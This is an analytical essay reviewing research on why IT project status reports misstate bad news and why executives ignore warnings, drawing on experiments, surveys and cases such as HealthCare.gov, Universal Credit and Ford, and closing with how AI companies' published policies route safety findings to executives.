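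The experiments also oversimplify the choice. As Keil and colleagues point out, they test only whether someone would report bad news or withhold it, but people can also misstate it. Ambler's project manager told his boss that the team found the project challenging, so he could honestly have said that he would report the problems, and he would have looked candid in any of these experiments.

The stories also assume an older way of working, with a single delivery date weeks or months away and, in Park and Keil's story, a manager who sees the developer once a month. A team that shows its customer working software every two weeks has less opportunity to hide a fault, but its members may still have to decide whether to mention a fault that the demonstration won't reveal.

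### What working managers say about themselves

Surveys of people who run real projects avoid some of these problems. In a survey of 561 project managers published in 2009, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith asked about each manager's relationship with the executive who received the reports. Three features of that relationship directly affected how much managers biased their reports: how much power the executive had, how much the manager trusted the executive, and how well the executive communicated.

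Two other features had indirect effects: how familiar the executive was with IT development, and whether the executive and the manager belonged to the same organisation. For example, an executive who doesn't know how software is built may find it harder to discuss problems with the manager, who may then be less open about them.

These results fit the experiments well. In Park and Keil's story, too, the manager's response to bad news mattered more than the company's formal channels for feedback. Both suggest that executives who want honest reports should examine their own behaviour before redesigning the reporting system. But the survey can't show what caused what. A manager who has been writing overly optimistic reports for months may start to avoid the executive, and then describe their relationship as having little trust and poor communication.

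The survey also found that optimistic biasing specifically lowered the quality of reports, which fits the advice in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* that a little pessimism does less harm. Projects with better reporting performed better, but it is less clear that the reports made them succeed. Managers of successful projects have less to hide, so the success could have made their reports more accurate.

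Another weakness is that the managers were rating their own reports. *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Smith and Thompson, 2005) had partly dealt with this by surveying senders and recipients of status reports separately. Both groups associated better reporting with better results for the task and the people involved, and the recipients also associated it with better results for the organisation. Managers' bias towards their own reports therefore doesn't fully explain the link, although recipients may also remember reports more kindly when a project has gone well.

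Keil and colleagues describe two further surveys by Smith, Thompson and Iacovou. In one, from 2013, people with higher career ambitions and people more inclined to take risks were more likely to misreport a project's status. The finding about risk suggests that misreporting isn't always timid. A manager who reports green on a red project is betting that the team can fix it before anyone notices, and the bet may look attractive to someone who wants a promotion this year.

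If ambition also helps people get promoted, the managers who pass reports up will tend to be more ambitious than the staff who draft them. Reports could then become greener at each level even if no manager is under more pressure than the one below. Ambler's description of the manager nearest the CIO as "more political yet" would fit this, but the survey didn't follow reports from one level to the next.

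In the other survey, from 2009, people who thought their organisation followed its rules strictly tended to misreport less, and those who thought self-interest dominated tended to misreport more. This agrees with what Anandasivam and Premm found about projects that lacked controls. Strict rules may leave less room for a convenient interpretation of "green". But people who misreport also have a motive to describe their workplace as self-interested, and asking the same person about their reporting and their workplace can't separate the two explanations.

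## Are executives kept in the dark, or do they ignore bad news?

Honest reports help only if somebody acts on them. Keil (1998), in *Blowing the Whistle*, interviewed 42 IT auditors, each about one project, and heard both about staff who withheld bad news and about senior managers who ignored it. One auditor thought that telling an executive vice president to kill a project he had championed for years would "probably be career suicide". Others did report trouble, and senior managers often ignored them. After one auditor wrote many reports and took the problem as high as possible, the auditor's superiors took the auditor to lunch, offered their thanks, and said the auditor was no longer needed.

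Keil called this the deaf effect. It offers another explanation for why executives seem to learn about failing projects so late. Keil, Smith and colleagues write in *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'* (2004) that senior managers can take weeks, months or even years to become fully aware of what has gone wrong. Some of that time may pass after the first warning. An executive who dismissed a warning in March and only believed it in October may sincerely remember learning about the problem in October.

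In *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear* (2016), Sarens and Nuijten examined 11 cases in which managers carried on after auditors had warned them. They sorted the managers' responses into not hearing the warning, ignoring it and overruling it. A manager who overrules an auditor has at least considered the warning, and may be right.

Both studies rely on the auditors' accounts. The auditors in the second study also chose a case they could easily recall, which probably favoured the most dramatic cases. The managers might have said the warnings were vague, or that the same auditor had been wrong before. Experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same warning and changing only who delivers it.

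### Who brings the warning

In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) ran a role-playing experiment in which an auditor reported bad news about a project. They varied the auditor's credibility, partly by describing some auditors as tending to "cry wolf". Participants who found the auditor credible considered the warning more relevant, and those who considered it more relevant were more willing to change course.

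Cuellar then added the messenger's role in an experiment described in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (2007). In it, 105 undergraduates imagined leading a project that management was pressing them to launch, just after they had received a report of serious problems. They had to decide whether to launch the system or hold it back for more testing. Cuellar varied the messenger's credibility and whether the messenger's job included reporting on projects. Both affected how relevant the students found the warning, as did their own sense of the risk. Students who found the warning more relevant were more willing to change course, and their perception of risk and appetite for it also affected the decision.

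In *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation and the Deaf Effect*, Lee and colleagues (2014) also found that people were more likely to ignore bad news from someone who lacked credibility or whose job did not include reporting it. Men perceived less risk than women and were more willing to take risks, so they were more likely to ignore the warning. The earlier evidence on gender is unclear. Cuellar, Keil and Johnson reported that the messenger's gender mattered, but Sarens and Nuijten describe the same experiment as showing an effect of the decision maker's gender.

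Executives can reasonably discount warnings from someone who often raises false alarms. If an auditor rates every project red, an executive can't tell from those ratings which ones are in trouble. Project managers who exaggerate problems to get more staff may therefore make executives less likely to listen to other people's warnings later.

The finding about roles is more worrying, because the programmers and testers who know the most about a fault often have no formal duty to report it to executives. If they go over their manager's head, they take a risk to deliver a warning that the executive is less likely to take seriously. The executive may reasonably wonder why the news didn't come from the project manager, but the project manager may be hiding it.

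Cuellar's later dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), combined three experiments with a case study. Cuellar concluded that decision makers also tend to dismiss bad news when they overestimate their control over a project or see their surroundings as highly political. In a political organisation, an executive may think a warning is a move by a rival department. Sometimes it is, but the warning can still be accurate.

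### Partner or policeman

Some of the auditors Keil interviewed thought people listened to them more when they acted as members of the team. One recalled telling a project manager, "We'll be the ugly people here." The audit department was offering to take the blame for bad news so that the manager could admit to the CIO that the deadline was impossible.

Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, tested this idea in two experiments. When participants saw the messenger as a partner, they considered the warning more relevant, thought the project was riskier and were less willing to continue with it. This effect was stronger among participants who felt they had a lot of control over the project, and weaker when the researchers described possible outcomes as losses instead of gains.

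People often take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. So a manager who sees stopping a project as wasting the money already spent may want to gamble on finishing it, even if a trusted colleague advises against it.

A 2018 thesis chapter, *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors*, repeated the test with 93 accounting students in Belgium, 78 of whom gave usable answers. Each student imagined being a senior vice president at an insurance company who had inherited PENSION-VIEW, a project to let customers see all their pension information in one place. The company expected to gain 60 million euros if it was the first insurer to offer this. Mr. Johnson, an internal auditor, had found serious problems and recommended that the project change course.

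Half the scenarios described Mr. Johnson as a trusted partner with a long history of helping project owners succeed, and the other half described him as a policeman with a long history of embarrassing them. The scenarios also varied in whether the executive board personally followed up on auditors' recommendations or ignored them.

Students who read that Mr. Johnson was a partner were about 0.8 of a standard deviation less willing to continue as planned than those who read that he was an opponent. This is a large effect, accounting for about 16 percent of the variation in their decisions. The board's support made no difference on average, but it seemed to help Mr. Johnson when he was an opponent and hurt him when he was a partner. Perhaps students trusted a helpful colleague less once the board stood behind him. This difference in the effect of the board's support only just reached statistical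 significance, and the four groups had about 20 students each, so the result needs repeating.

The partner effect may also be larger in the experiment than it would be at work. Students given the hostile description read, in capital letters, that Mr. Johnson was "NOT TO BE TRUSTED", which comes close to telling them to ignore him. Few real auditors have such a simple reputation. The students averaged about three months' work experience, although Nuijten and colleagues had found consistent results with students and practitioners.

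The experiment also counts anyone who wants to continue as more deaf to the warning. But with 60 million euros at stake, some students may have taken the warning seriously and still thought it was worth trying to launch first. Their decision alone doesn't distinguish them from students who ignored the warning.

### Carrying on after bad news

The deaf effect is one route to escalation of commitment. In an earlier survey by Keil and a colleague, IT auditors estimated that 30 to 40 percent of projects escalated. Projects can also escalate when nobody has given a warning. When somebody has, researchers can ask why the warning didn't work.

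Sarens and Nuijten describe two common reasons for carrying on. One is the sunk cost effect, the feeling that an organisation has spent too much to quit. The other is the completion effect, the feeling that it is too close to the end to quit.

Whether these feelings lead to a mistake depends on how the cost of finishing compares with the value of the finished system. Suppose a company has spent £80 million on a system that will be worth £30 million when finished. If finishing it will cost another £40 million, the company should stop, because continuing would lose a further £10 million. If finishing it will cost only £10 million, the company should continue, because it would gain £20 million from this point on. The whole project was a bad investment in both cases, but the company cannot recover the £80 million.

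An executive who continues after bad news is therefore not always escalating. The decision depends on the remaining cost, which an optimistic report is likely to understate. If the project manager says £10 million when the true figure is £40 million, the executive can do the arithmetic correctly and still make the wrong decision. This can happen repeatedly on a project that stays "nearly finished" for months. According to Sarens and Nuijten, a 2004 comparison of managers and students found that senior managers were especially inclined to disregard unfavourable information when a project was close to completion.

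The wording of a forecast matters as well as its numbers. Heng, Tan and Wei (2003), in *Willingness to Continue with Software Projects*, asked people to decide whether to continue developing a product called CONFIG. A consultant had originally forecast that it would win half the market, then midway through development changed the forecast to either 75 or 25 percent. Some participants read the new forecast as the share CONFIG would win, and others as the share it would fail to win. The researchers also varied how accountable participants were for the project, since managers tend to feel more responsible for projects they started than for ones they inherited.

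When accountability was high, the consultant's forecast and its wording each affected people's willingness to continue the project, whereas under low accountability the effect of one depended on the other. If executives react the same way, the rewording of Ambler's report could have done harm even if accurate figures had been attached.

The deaf effect can occur even when the messenger is senior. Keil gives the example of Taurus, a project to automate trade settlement on the London Stock Exchange. The exchange's chief executive had to persuade other powerful people that the project might have to stop. He recalled that "they were fighting to find some reason to carry on". The management scholar Helga Drummond, who studied the project, argued that decision makers cling to a story about why a system is essential and won't change course until another story replaces it.

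### What people knew before the failures

CONFIRM was a failed $125 million reservation system that AMRIS, an American Airlines affiliate, was building in a joint venture with Marriott, Hilton and Budget Rent-a-Car. According to Keil and colleagues, the project's executives claimed to be surprised and blamed employees.

Effy Oz's 1994 account, *When Professional Standards Are Lax*, suggests that explanation is incomplete. Employees doubted the schedule, and managers told them to change their revised dates to match the original plan. When a consultant AMRIS had hired to evaluate the project wrote a critical report, a vice president who disliked the report buried it and dismissed the consultant. The partners cancelled the project in 1992.

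The vice president would not listen to the consultant, and by burying the report he also kept its contents from everyone above him. When bad news has to pass through several managers, one who refuses to listen leaves those above uninformed. The chief executive may therefore be telling the truth when claiming not to have known. But the partners and AMR, the parent company of AMRIS, sued one another and settled out of court, so both sides had reason to slant their accounts, and no judge tested them at trial.

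When HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, launched in October 2013, many visitors could not create an account or buy a plan. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* quotes a White House spokesman who also claimed surprise, saying, "Nobody anticipated the size and scope of the problems".

In a 2016 case study, the US health department's inspector general counted 18 written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013 about problems with the project, such as poor planning and an unrealistic schedule. In spring 2013 the consultancy McKinsey also briefed senior officials, including some at the White House, about the risk of launching without enough testing. The agency building the website, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, launched it on schedule anyway.

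The spokesman may still have been sincere about the "size and scope", because the 18 warnings were spread over two years and a large agency, and no one official necessarily read them all. The inspector general mostly blamed a lack of clear leadership, which left the agency unable to see how serious the problems were. It was also unclear who should act, and the inspector general's case study described a culture that resisted both passing on bad news and acting on it.

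Britain's Universal Credit programme had the same combination. The National Audit Office's 2013 report, *Universal Credit: early progress*, found that reviewers had repeatedly warned the Department for Work and Pensions that it lacked a detailed blueprint of how the new benefit would work. The department made some progress in 2011 and early 2012 but didn't resolve the problem. The auditors also found that the programme team had developed a "fortress" mentality and a culture of reporting good news, which discouraged people from discussing risks.

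By April 2013 the department had spent £425 million on the programme. It had to scale back its plan to introduce the benefit nationally that autumn, and it wrote off £34 million of IT. In early 2013, after the government's Major Projects Authority raised serious concerns, the authority's head took charge of the programme for about three months to reset it.

Outsiders had told the department's leaders about the missing blueprint, so the leaders didn't need candid staff to learn about it. They relied more on the programme team to learn how everyday work was going. Staff silence and leaders' deafness to warnings may therefore have hidden different problems on the same programme. The warnings are also much easier to find in the record than instances of staff staying silent, because they came from official reviews.

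In Britain's Post Office scandal, the system was already in use, so warnings also came from its users. The self-employed people who ran Post Office branches complained for years that the Horizon accounting system showed shortfalls they couldn't explain. The Post Office pursued many of them for the money and prosecuted hundreds. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about.

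The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Former chief executive Paula Vennells had told the inquiry in 2024 that she had been too trusting and that colleagues hadn't given her some important information. "Should have known" can apply whether staff withheld bad news or executives ignored it, because executives have some responsibility for finding out, especially when hundreds of people are making the same complaint.

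### The trouble with looking back

These four cases show that executives can be uninformed, ignore warnings, or both, but they can't show which is more common, because governments rarely hold inquiries into projects that succeed. The inspector general found 18 warnings about HealthCare.gov, but nobody knows how many a typical successful project of that size receives. If successful projects also receive 18, an official who ignores the eighteenth isn't being unusually careless. GAO found that agencies considered some projects healthy despite long lists of serious risks, and some of those agencies were probably right.

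Hindsight makes this worse, because an investigator who knows that a website crashed can search two years of documents for sentences that predicted it. The officials received those sentences mixed in with reassurances and false alarms. A fair test would have people judge the same documents without knowing the outcome.

The witnesses also have an interest in avoiding blame. Executives can escape some of it by saying nobody told them, while staff and auditors can do so by saying they warned everyone. A dated memo can show that a warning existed, but it may not show how clearly the author explained it in person or whether the recipient read it. Records also provide more evidence of the deaf effect than of silence, because a warning that nobody wrote down leaves no trace. In some organisations, staff who expect an inquiry may write warnings mainly to protect themselves.

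### How silence and deafness feed each other

One auditor told Keil that senior managers hadn't believed a warning because the head of information systems, the operations manager and the project manager had told them otherwise. On this account, the managers were choosing between conflicting reports, most of them reassuring, rather than refusing to listen to bad news in general.

Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 projects are red. The auditor warns about 160 of them and mistakenly warns about 160 of the other 800, so half of the 320 warnings are right. The project managers report green on 152 of the 160 projects that the auditor mistakenly warns about. Because they often hide trouble, they also report green on 96 of the 160 red projects that the auditor warns about.

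In this invented company, an executive will see an auditor's warning and a manager's green report together 248 times. The project will be red in 96 of those cases, or 39 percent. But suppose the executive trusts the managers and thinks they would report green on only 8 of the 160 red projects. The executive will then expect 8 red cases alongside the 152 that are not red, and will estimate the chance of trouble as 8 in 160, or 5 percent.

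Before hearing from anyone, the executive would have put the chance that the project was in trouble at 20 percent. The auditor's warning alone should raise that to 50 percent, and the manager's green report should then lower it only to 39 percent. Instead, it falls to 5 percent because the executive trusts the managers too much. The executive appears to ignore the auditor, but has reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief about the managers. This example assumes that the auditor and the manager judge the project independently. If both rely on the same faulty data, their reports should carry less weight.

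Optimism at the top can also come from fear further down. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, interviewed 76 people about Nokia's decline in smartphones, including top and middle managers, engineers and outside experts. The top managers were afraid of rivals and of disappointing investors. They pressed middle managers to develop new phones quickly but didn't fully tell them how serious the threat was. The middle managers were more afraid of their superiors and of losing status, and they gave optimistic reports about what the company's software could do and when it would be ready.

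The top managers then believed that Nokia was technically stronger than it was, so they demanded more, which put the middle managers under more pressure to promise things they couldn't deliver. Neither group had a full picture, because the people who understood the competition and the people who understood the software weren't open with each other.

The interviewees were recalling these events after Nokia had lost the market, when it may have been more comfortable to say they had been too afraid to speak than to admit they had been wrong. The interviews also can't show that honest reports would have saved the company, since Apple and Google might have beaten it anyway. But they do show how executives who never decide to ignore a warning can still help create the silence they later complain about.

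In the trade publication Carrier Management, Iacovou called overconfidence "an occupational hazard in the executive suite" and warned that executives who don't take bad news seriously risk creating a climate of silence. This fits Park and Keil's experiment, in which students who expected a bad reaction from management were much less willing to report a bug. One auditor Keil interviewed had blown the whistle once, lost the job, and decided never to take that risk again with a house and family to support.

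As more people keep quiet, the few who still speak up will sound less credible because nobody else confirms what they say. Executives may then dismiss them, and staff who notice may keep quiet too. No studies follow this cycle among both staff and executives through a whole project, so it is plausible but not established.

Keil's interviews also include a case in which trust had the opposite effect. An audit manager who thought a new system could bring down the company's core business considered quitting before deciding to report the risk. The manager went to the audit director, the case reached the board, and the board cancelled the project. The manager said that executives' existing trust in the audit group had helped, and that the audit director had been supportive.

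## Do audits and other remedies make status reports more honest?

Keil and colleagues studied a US state that audited its major IT projects and concluded that audits can encourage misreporting, which they found on nearly every project they looked at. Audits are an obvious remedy when executives can't rely on what project teams tell them, and in principle they should have the opposite effect. Staff who expect someone to check their reports should be less tempted to shade them, and a good auditor should catch those who do it anyway.

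### Nine audited projects

The state's legislature had created an oversight board for IT projects, and agencies could not spend state money on a major project without the board's certification. Agencies sent the board a status report every month. Quality assurance staff, who acted as the board's auditors, checked the reports and questioned the agencies. Board members could then question the agencies again in public meetings.

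When the research began, the board was overseeing 37 projects at 17 agencies. Keil and colleagues chose nine projects, at six agencies, that varied in size, stage and technology. The board rated eight of them green and one yellow. Over ten months the researchers held 118 interviews with 95 people, including programmers, users, contractors, agency CIOs, auditors and two board members.

Their main example is Project A, a statewide system for police, fire and rescue services. More than 50,000 people were eventually supposed to use it. After five years and over $25 million, only three counties were using it, as a pilot.

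### The cycle of distrust

The trouble between Project A's agency and the board began with an earlier system. The agency's CIO at the time expected the board to dislike the system's design, so she built it without asking for certification. The board found out just before the launch and interrogated her successor in public. Managers on Project A believed that the board had since treated their agency more harshly than others.

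They also thought board members didn't read their reports. Managers at other agencies had similar complaints. One described having to answer questions without preparation in front of up to 50 people, and asked why anyone with a troubled project would go to such a meeting for help.

Managers who see scrutiny as unfair and useless try to disclose as little as possible. One manager on Project A felt trapped because the board would use any information he gave it against him, and would accuse him of hiding things if he gave it none. Some senior managers admitted to "self-censoring", and some of their subordinates answered only the exact questions auditors asked. When an auditor asked one project manager whether he had a schedule for which counties would get the system next, he said no. He knew the order but didn't have the dates yet. Soon afterwards, the head of his own agency complained that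 the team had no schedule.

Auditors who notice evasive answers conclude that the team is either incompetent or deceiving them. One board member had lost faith in Project A's managers over years of hearing that the solution was one month away. The auditors therefore asked more questions, and eventually the board withdrew the project's certification and approved only a planning process. Extra scrutiny makes managers more resentful and guarded, so the cycle repeats. Keil and colleagues think both sides were behaving rationally, given what each believed about the other.

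The researchers asked two of the auditors to rate their confidence in all 33 reports that agencies submitted in one month. The average was about 67 percent, and no report scored above 90. The auditors put a lot of effort into following up 7 of the 13 reports they rated at 60 percent or lower, but only 3 of the 20 they rated higher.

### How teams misreported

Much of the misreporting did not require a false statement. When the researchers asked the auditors whether teams were lying, they tended to answer that the teams were only withholding things. These are some of the tactics that interviewees described:

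| Tactic | What the team did | What the auditors saw |
|---|---|---|
| Burying a fact | Listed more training than it could finish by the deadline, without marking it as a risk | A detailed training plan |
| Moving unfinished work | Shifted about $150,000 of work into a "phase 2" and a "phase 3", both too small for the board to oversee | A completed project |
| Shrinking the product | Removed functions from each release | Releases arriving on time |
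| Relabelling spending | Spent part of a $500,000 fund for data records on hardware and training | An operating cost for data |
| Choosing the numbers | Reported contractors at the budgeted $60 an hour although they cost more | Labour costs on budget |

Project F's agency named an experienced and trusted manager as the official project manager, while one of the system's users actually ran the project. Other agencies reportedly split their projects into pieces costing less than $500,000, which kept them away from the board altogether.

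The auditors caught some tricks but missed others. They noticed when a team kept the final deadline but moved all the dates leading up to it, or reported the hours it had planned to work instead of the hours it had worked. They did not discover what had happened to the $500,000, and one of them told the researchers that the agency hadn't tried to hide anything. They kept their list of more than 100 checks secret because they thought teams would otherwise write reports to pass them.

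### Did the audits cause the misreporting?

The researchers' counts of affected projects conflict. In describing their method, they report seeing the full cycle of distrust on five projects and parts of it on the other four. In their findings, they report no misreporting and no part of the cycle on Project E, which leaves eight projects at most. Their project-by-project summary also covers only eight because it omits Project I, even though a supervisor on that project described the impossible training plan. The most consistent reading is that eight of the nine projects had some misreporting. Some of that misreporting may have been just bad work, such as Project G's 12 pages of issues with no record of what anyone was doing about them.

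The audits' role is harder to judge because the study had no unaudited projects for comparison. A difficult project could make managers evasive and auditors suspicious even if neither caused the other. On Project A, the agency had hidden a whole system before the board started treating the agency harshly. Managers who had misled auditors also had a reason to describe the auditors as unfair.

Some projects don't fit the idea that scrutiny causes misreporting. On Project D, the team moved unfinished work into later phases even though the auditors gave the project little attention. Scrutiny seems to have worked on Project B, where the agency had paid out half the contractor's budget for a tenth of the promised functions. After the auditors threatened an external audit at the agency's expense, the managers changed how they reported, and the auditors eventually reduced their scrutiny.

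Auditors also scrutinized Project E closely and insisted on attending its monthly steering meetings, which angered the managers. But the team had spent time with the auditors and agreed with them on what its reports should contain, and Keil and colleagues credit this agreement for the honest reporting that followed. This remedy takes little effort and is worth copying, though a team that meets with its auditors may be more candid to begin with.

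Project E looked healthier than it was even though its reporting was honest. Its original budget was $26 million, and by the end of the study its expected cost was about $100 million. Partway through the study, the board rated it green both overall and for budget. The overrun may have become clear only later, or the board may have been comparing the spending with a revised budget. If the board was using a revised budget, the team could truthfully report every month that it was on budget.

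The audits certainly caused some of the tactics, such as splitting projects to stay under the $500,000 threshold. But without the audits, the board would have known less about the projects that teams did report. Audits can therefore increase misreporting and still leave the people at the top better informed. Keil and colleagues propose that heavy auditing leads to more misreporting, but they leave this for others to test. They add that public humiliation may have made misreporting worse in this state than it would be in a private company, although managers resented being questioned in private almost as much.

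### Auditors who hold back

An audit also depends on the auditor being willing to report what they find. In an earlier survey that Keil cites, IT auditors largely agreed (4.13 out of 5 on average) that detecting and reporting runaway projects was part of their job. Yet many of the auditors Keil interviewed for research he later published with Daniel Robey were unwilling to do it. One said that internal auditors are never really independent because they work for the same organisation, and that some report to the person running the project. Another had worked at a company where the audit department "was like a joke", and thought auditors had far more influence in banks, which have large audit staffs.

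In several cases an outside auditor or consultant raised the alarm. One audit or consulting team told the CIO and the finance chief that it would walk out unless the project changed. Outsiders probably have less to lose than employees, but they aren't safe either, as the case of the consultant who criticised CONFIRM shows. Keil's interviewees had all volunteered for a follow-up study, and he raised whistle-blowing with only about 30 of the 42, so we can't tell from the interviews how many auditors keep quiet.

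The state's auditors also softened bad news. They usually noted a concern on a project's summary page first, and rated the project yellow only if the next monthly report didn't address it. This gave the agency fair warning but delayed a yellow rating by at least 30 days. One auditor, who said "hell, I don't want to give anybody bad news", sympathised with teams that put off reporting a problem in the hope of fixing it.

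Project teams may tell friendlier auditors more, as Nuijten and colleagues' experiments on auditors as partners or opponents might suggest. But Keil and colleagues warn that an auditor who gets too close to a team may not challenge serious misreporting. They mention rotating staff between project management and auditing, and giving auditors a stake in a project's success. Both would help auditors and project managers understand each other, but an auditor who is rewarded when a project succeeds has a new reason to report its status as green.

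### Advice from 14 studies

*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, by the same four researchers, draws on 14 studies, each involving at least one of them, to advise executives about five "inconvenient truths". Staff don't reliably report trouble, and they have many reasons for misreporting. Aggressive auditing can't fix misreporting, and putting a senior executive in charge may make it worse. Executives also often ignore bad news when they get it.

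The studies support the diagnosis well, but the article cites no company that followed its advice and then measured whether its reports became more honest. For example, the article recommends that executives check a status report with other people close to the project, at several levels of the organisation. This would have helped Ambler's CIO, who learned the truth from one conversation with a team member. But a project manager who learns that the sponsor is questioning the programmers may see it as the kind of scrutiny the state's managers resented.

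The article also recommends a questionnaire that asks employees about the ethical climate of their unit. People tend to misreport more when they see self-interest around them, so executives could use the answers to decide where to look for misreporting. But once employees know the questionnaire's purpose, those in the units with the most to hide have the strongest reason to give flattering answers.

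The researchers suggest building trust through quarterly meetings where auditors and project managers discuss successes and lessons. They warn in the article that once a cycle of distrust is firmly established, such efforts "will no longer be fruitful". In their academic paper of the same year, they were more hopeful and proposed breaking the cycle by having each side reveal its secret tactics to the other. They expected this to work but acknowledged that it still had to be tried. The auditors with the 100 secret checks had already considered and rejected part of that idea.

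Later summaries stated the finding about audits with more certainty. Carrier Management wrote that "Audit teams help to proliferate misreporting", which a study of nine audited projects cannot establish.

### A project office as a second line

For projects with a powerful sponsor, *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* recommends that the project manager report both to the sponsor and to a project management office, a central team that supports an organisation's projects. The head of the office would act as a mentor with less power over the manager's career than the sponsor. Managers in the researchers' survey biased their reports more when the executive had more power over them, so they might be franker with a mentor. That inference is reasonable, but the researchers didn't compare projects with and without such an office.

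The sponsor may not hear more even if the mentor does. Ronald Thompson, one of the four researchers, told Carrier Management that managers could turn to the office "instead of running that information up to a supervisor". This works well if the office can solve the problem, but otherwise the bad news has to pass through one more person before it reaches someone who can.

One office may also struggle to be both a mentor and a collector of reports. Mark Mullaly, a columnist on project management, says a new project office's most common first job is to be the central point for status reporting. Managers could easily come to see it as another auditor. In the US state, a senior project office official at one agency admitted putting as little effort as possible into the monthly reports because the agencies got no value from them. An office like that shares the project teams' view of reporting and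 is unlikely to make the teams more candid.

### Anonymous channels

Anonymity should help people who would speak up if they weren't afraid for their jobs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US-listed companies to offer employees an anonymous way to report financial wrongdoing. But people take anonymous reports less seriously.

In an experiment described in the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), James Hunton and Jacob Rose gave 83 experienced members of company audit committees an allegation of financial wrongdoing by executives. The members found it less credible when it was anonymous, and often chose not to investigate it even though it was very serious. They also found it less credible when it threatened their own reputations. An anonymous channel may therefore encourage staff to report problems but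 make executives take those reports less seriously.

Part of the problem may be that nobody can ask an anonymous messenger questions. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* tested systems that let investigators and whistle-blowers keep talking while the whistle-blower stays anonymous, and the results favoured using them.

Evidence from real companies is more encouraging. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies whose employees used internal whistleblowing systems more actively faced fewer lawsuits, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. An earlier summary, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*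 (Stubben and Welch, 2018), argued that a large number of reports doesn't necessarily mean a company has more problems, because it can also mean that managers are trying to catch them early. Likewise, if more projects are rated red after a reform, the reason may be that managers are trying to catch problems early.

However, companies that encourage internal reports may also be better managed in other ways, which could explain why they face fewer lawsuits. The reports came from a hotline vendor's clients and covered matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, whereas a late IT project usually involves no misconduct. And if only three people know about a fault, their boss can probably guess who reported it. Anonymous channels may help when a manager is deliberately hiding a serious problem, but they are poorly suited to routine monthly status reports.

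### Rewarding the first red

The evidence is better for having leaders welcome bad news. In Park and Keil's experiment, a manager's reaction to bad news had a larger effect than the company's formal channels. In Conlee and Tesser's experiment, people passed on more bad news to someone who had asked for it. Rewards for accurate reporting also seem to help, at least among the Americans in the 2003 comparison with Singapore. However, the IT experiments measured only participants' intentions.

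The best-known real example is an anecdote about Ford, which was on its way to losing $12.6 billion in 2006 when Alan Mulally arrived from Boeing that September as its new chief executive. *The “tipping point” in Ford’s turnaround* (Sellers, 2010) reports the story as Mark Fields, who ran Ford's business in the Americas, later told it at a conference. "We had a culture where, if you reported bad news, you were done," he said. At a meeting of senior executives, all the charts were green until Fields showed a red one for the launch of a new car, the Edge. The room went silent, and then Mulally started clapping.

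Mulally's own version, in Fortune's *Fixing up Ford* (2009), adds that he had first reminded the executives how much money Ford was losing and asked whether anything wasn't going well. Fields then admitted that the Edge had a problem with its rear lift gate and wasn't ready for production. Mulally clapped and thanked him for the "clear visibility". Mulally recalled that the charts were "all rainbows" by the following week.

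Sellers calls the colours standard practice at Ford, while Fortune credits Mulally with introducing them. If they were new, executives may have reported green early on partly because they were cautious with an unfamiliar system and boss. Fields and Mulally were also describing their own success several years later, and neither said how many reds appeared or how many were accurate.

Besides applauding, Mulally tied executives' bonuses to the results of the whole company instead of their own divisions, according to the journalist Bryce Hoffman, quoted in Michigan Public's *How Ford's CEO Helped Restore The 'American Icon'* (2012). That gave an executive less reason to hide a problem from colleagues who might help solve it. Mulally also said he had stopped the practice of humiliating executives with questions. Like the state's managers, Fields had to report a problem in front of an audience,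 so the difference may lie in how they expected the audience to react.

Fields's later career probably mattered too. He kept his job, and by 2009 Fortune was naming him as a likely successor to Mulally. Colleagues could see that reporting the first red had not ended his career, and a memo about openness could not have given them that evidence. But he may have been willing to report a red because his position was already strong.

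Ford kept using the colours. *Working as One Team*, the company's own description of its weekly review, presents them as part of a change in culture and says that teams work together to turn reds into greens as quickly as possible. A manager can turn a red into a green by fixing the problem or by changing the colour too soon.

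## How does safety news reach executives in AI companies?

When a safety team at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind finds that a new model could be dangerous, executives are supposed to receive a written judgement on whether the model has crossed a threshold the company set in advance. All three companies publish their rules for this, but outsiders know much less about how the rules work in practice.

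### Who reports and who decides

Anthropic publishes its findings in a Risk Report every three to six months. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its specialists assess the risks and draft the report, then ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and the colleagues' comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or releasing models.

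Sending colleagues' comments along with the report is a useful safeguard. The managers above Scott Ambler's team replaced the team's wording, so the CIO never saw the original. Anthropic's chief executive should see colleagues' objections even if the drafters reject them, provided somebody has written them down.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, normally receive the report after the decision. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose.

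Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The 30 days begin when the company reaches that conclusion, not when a tester first suspects it, so reluctance to reach it would also delay publication.

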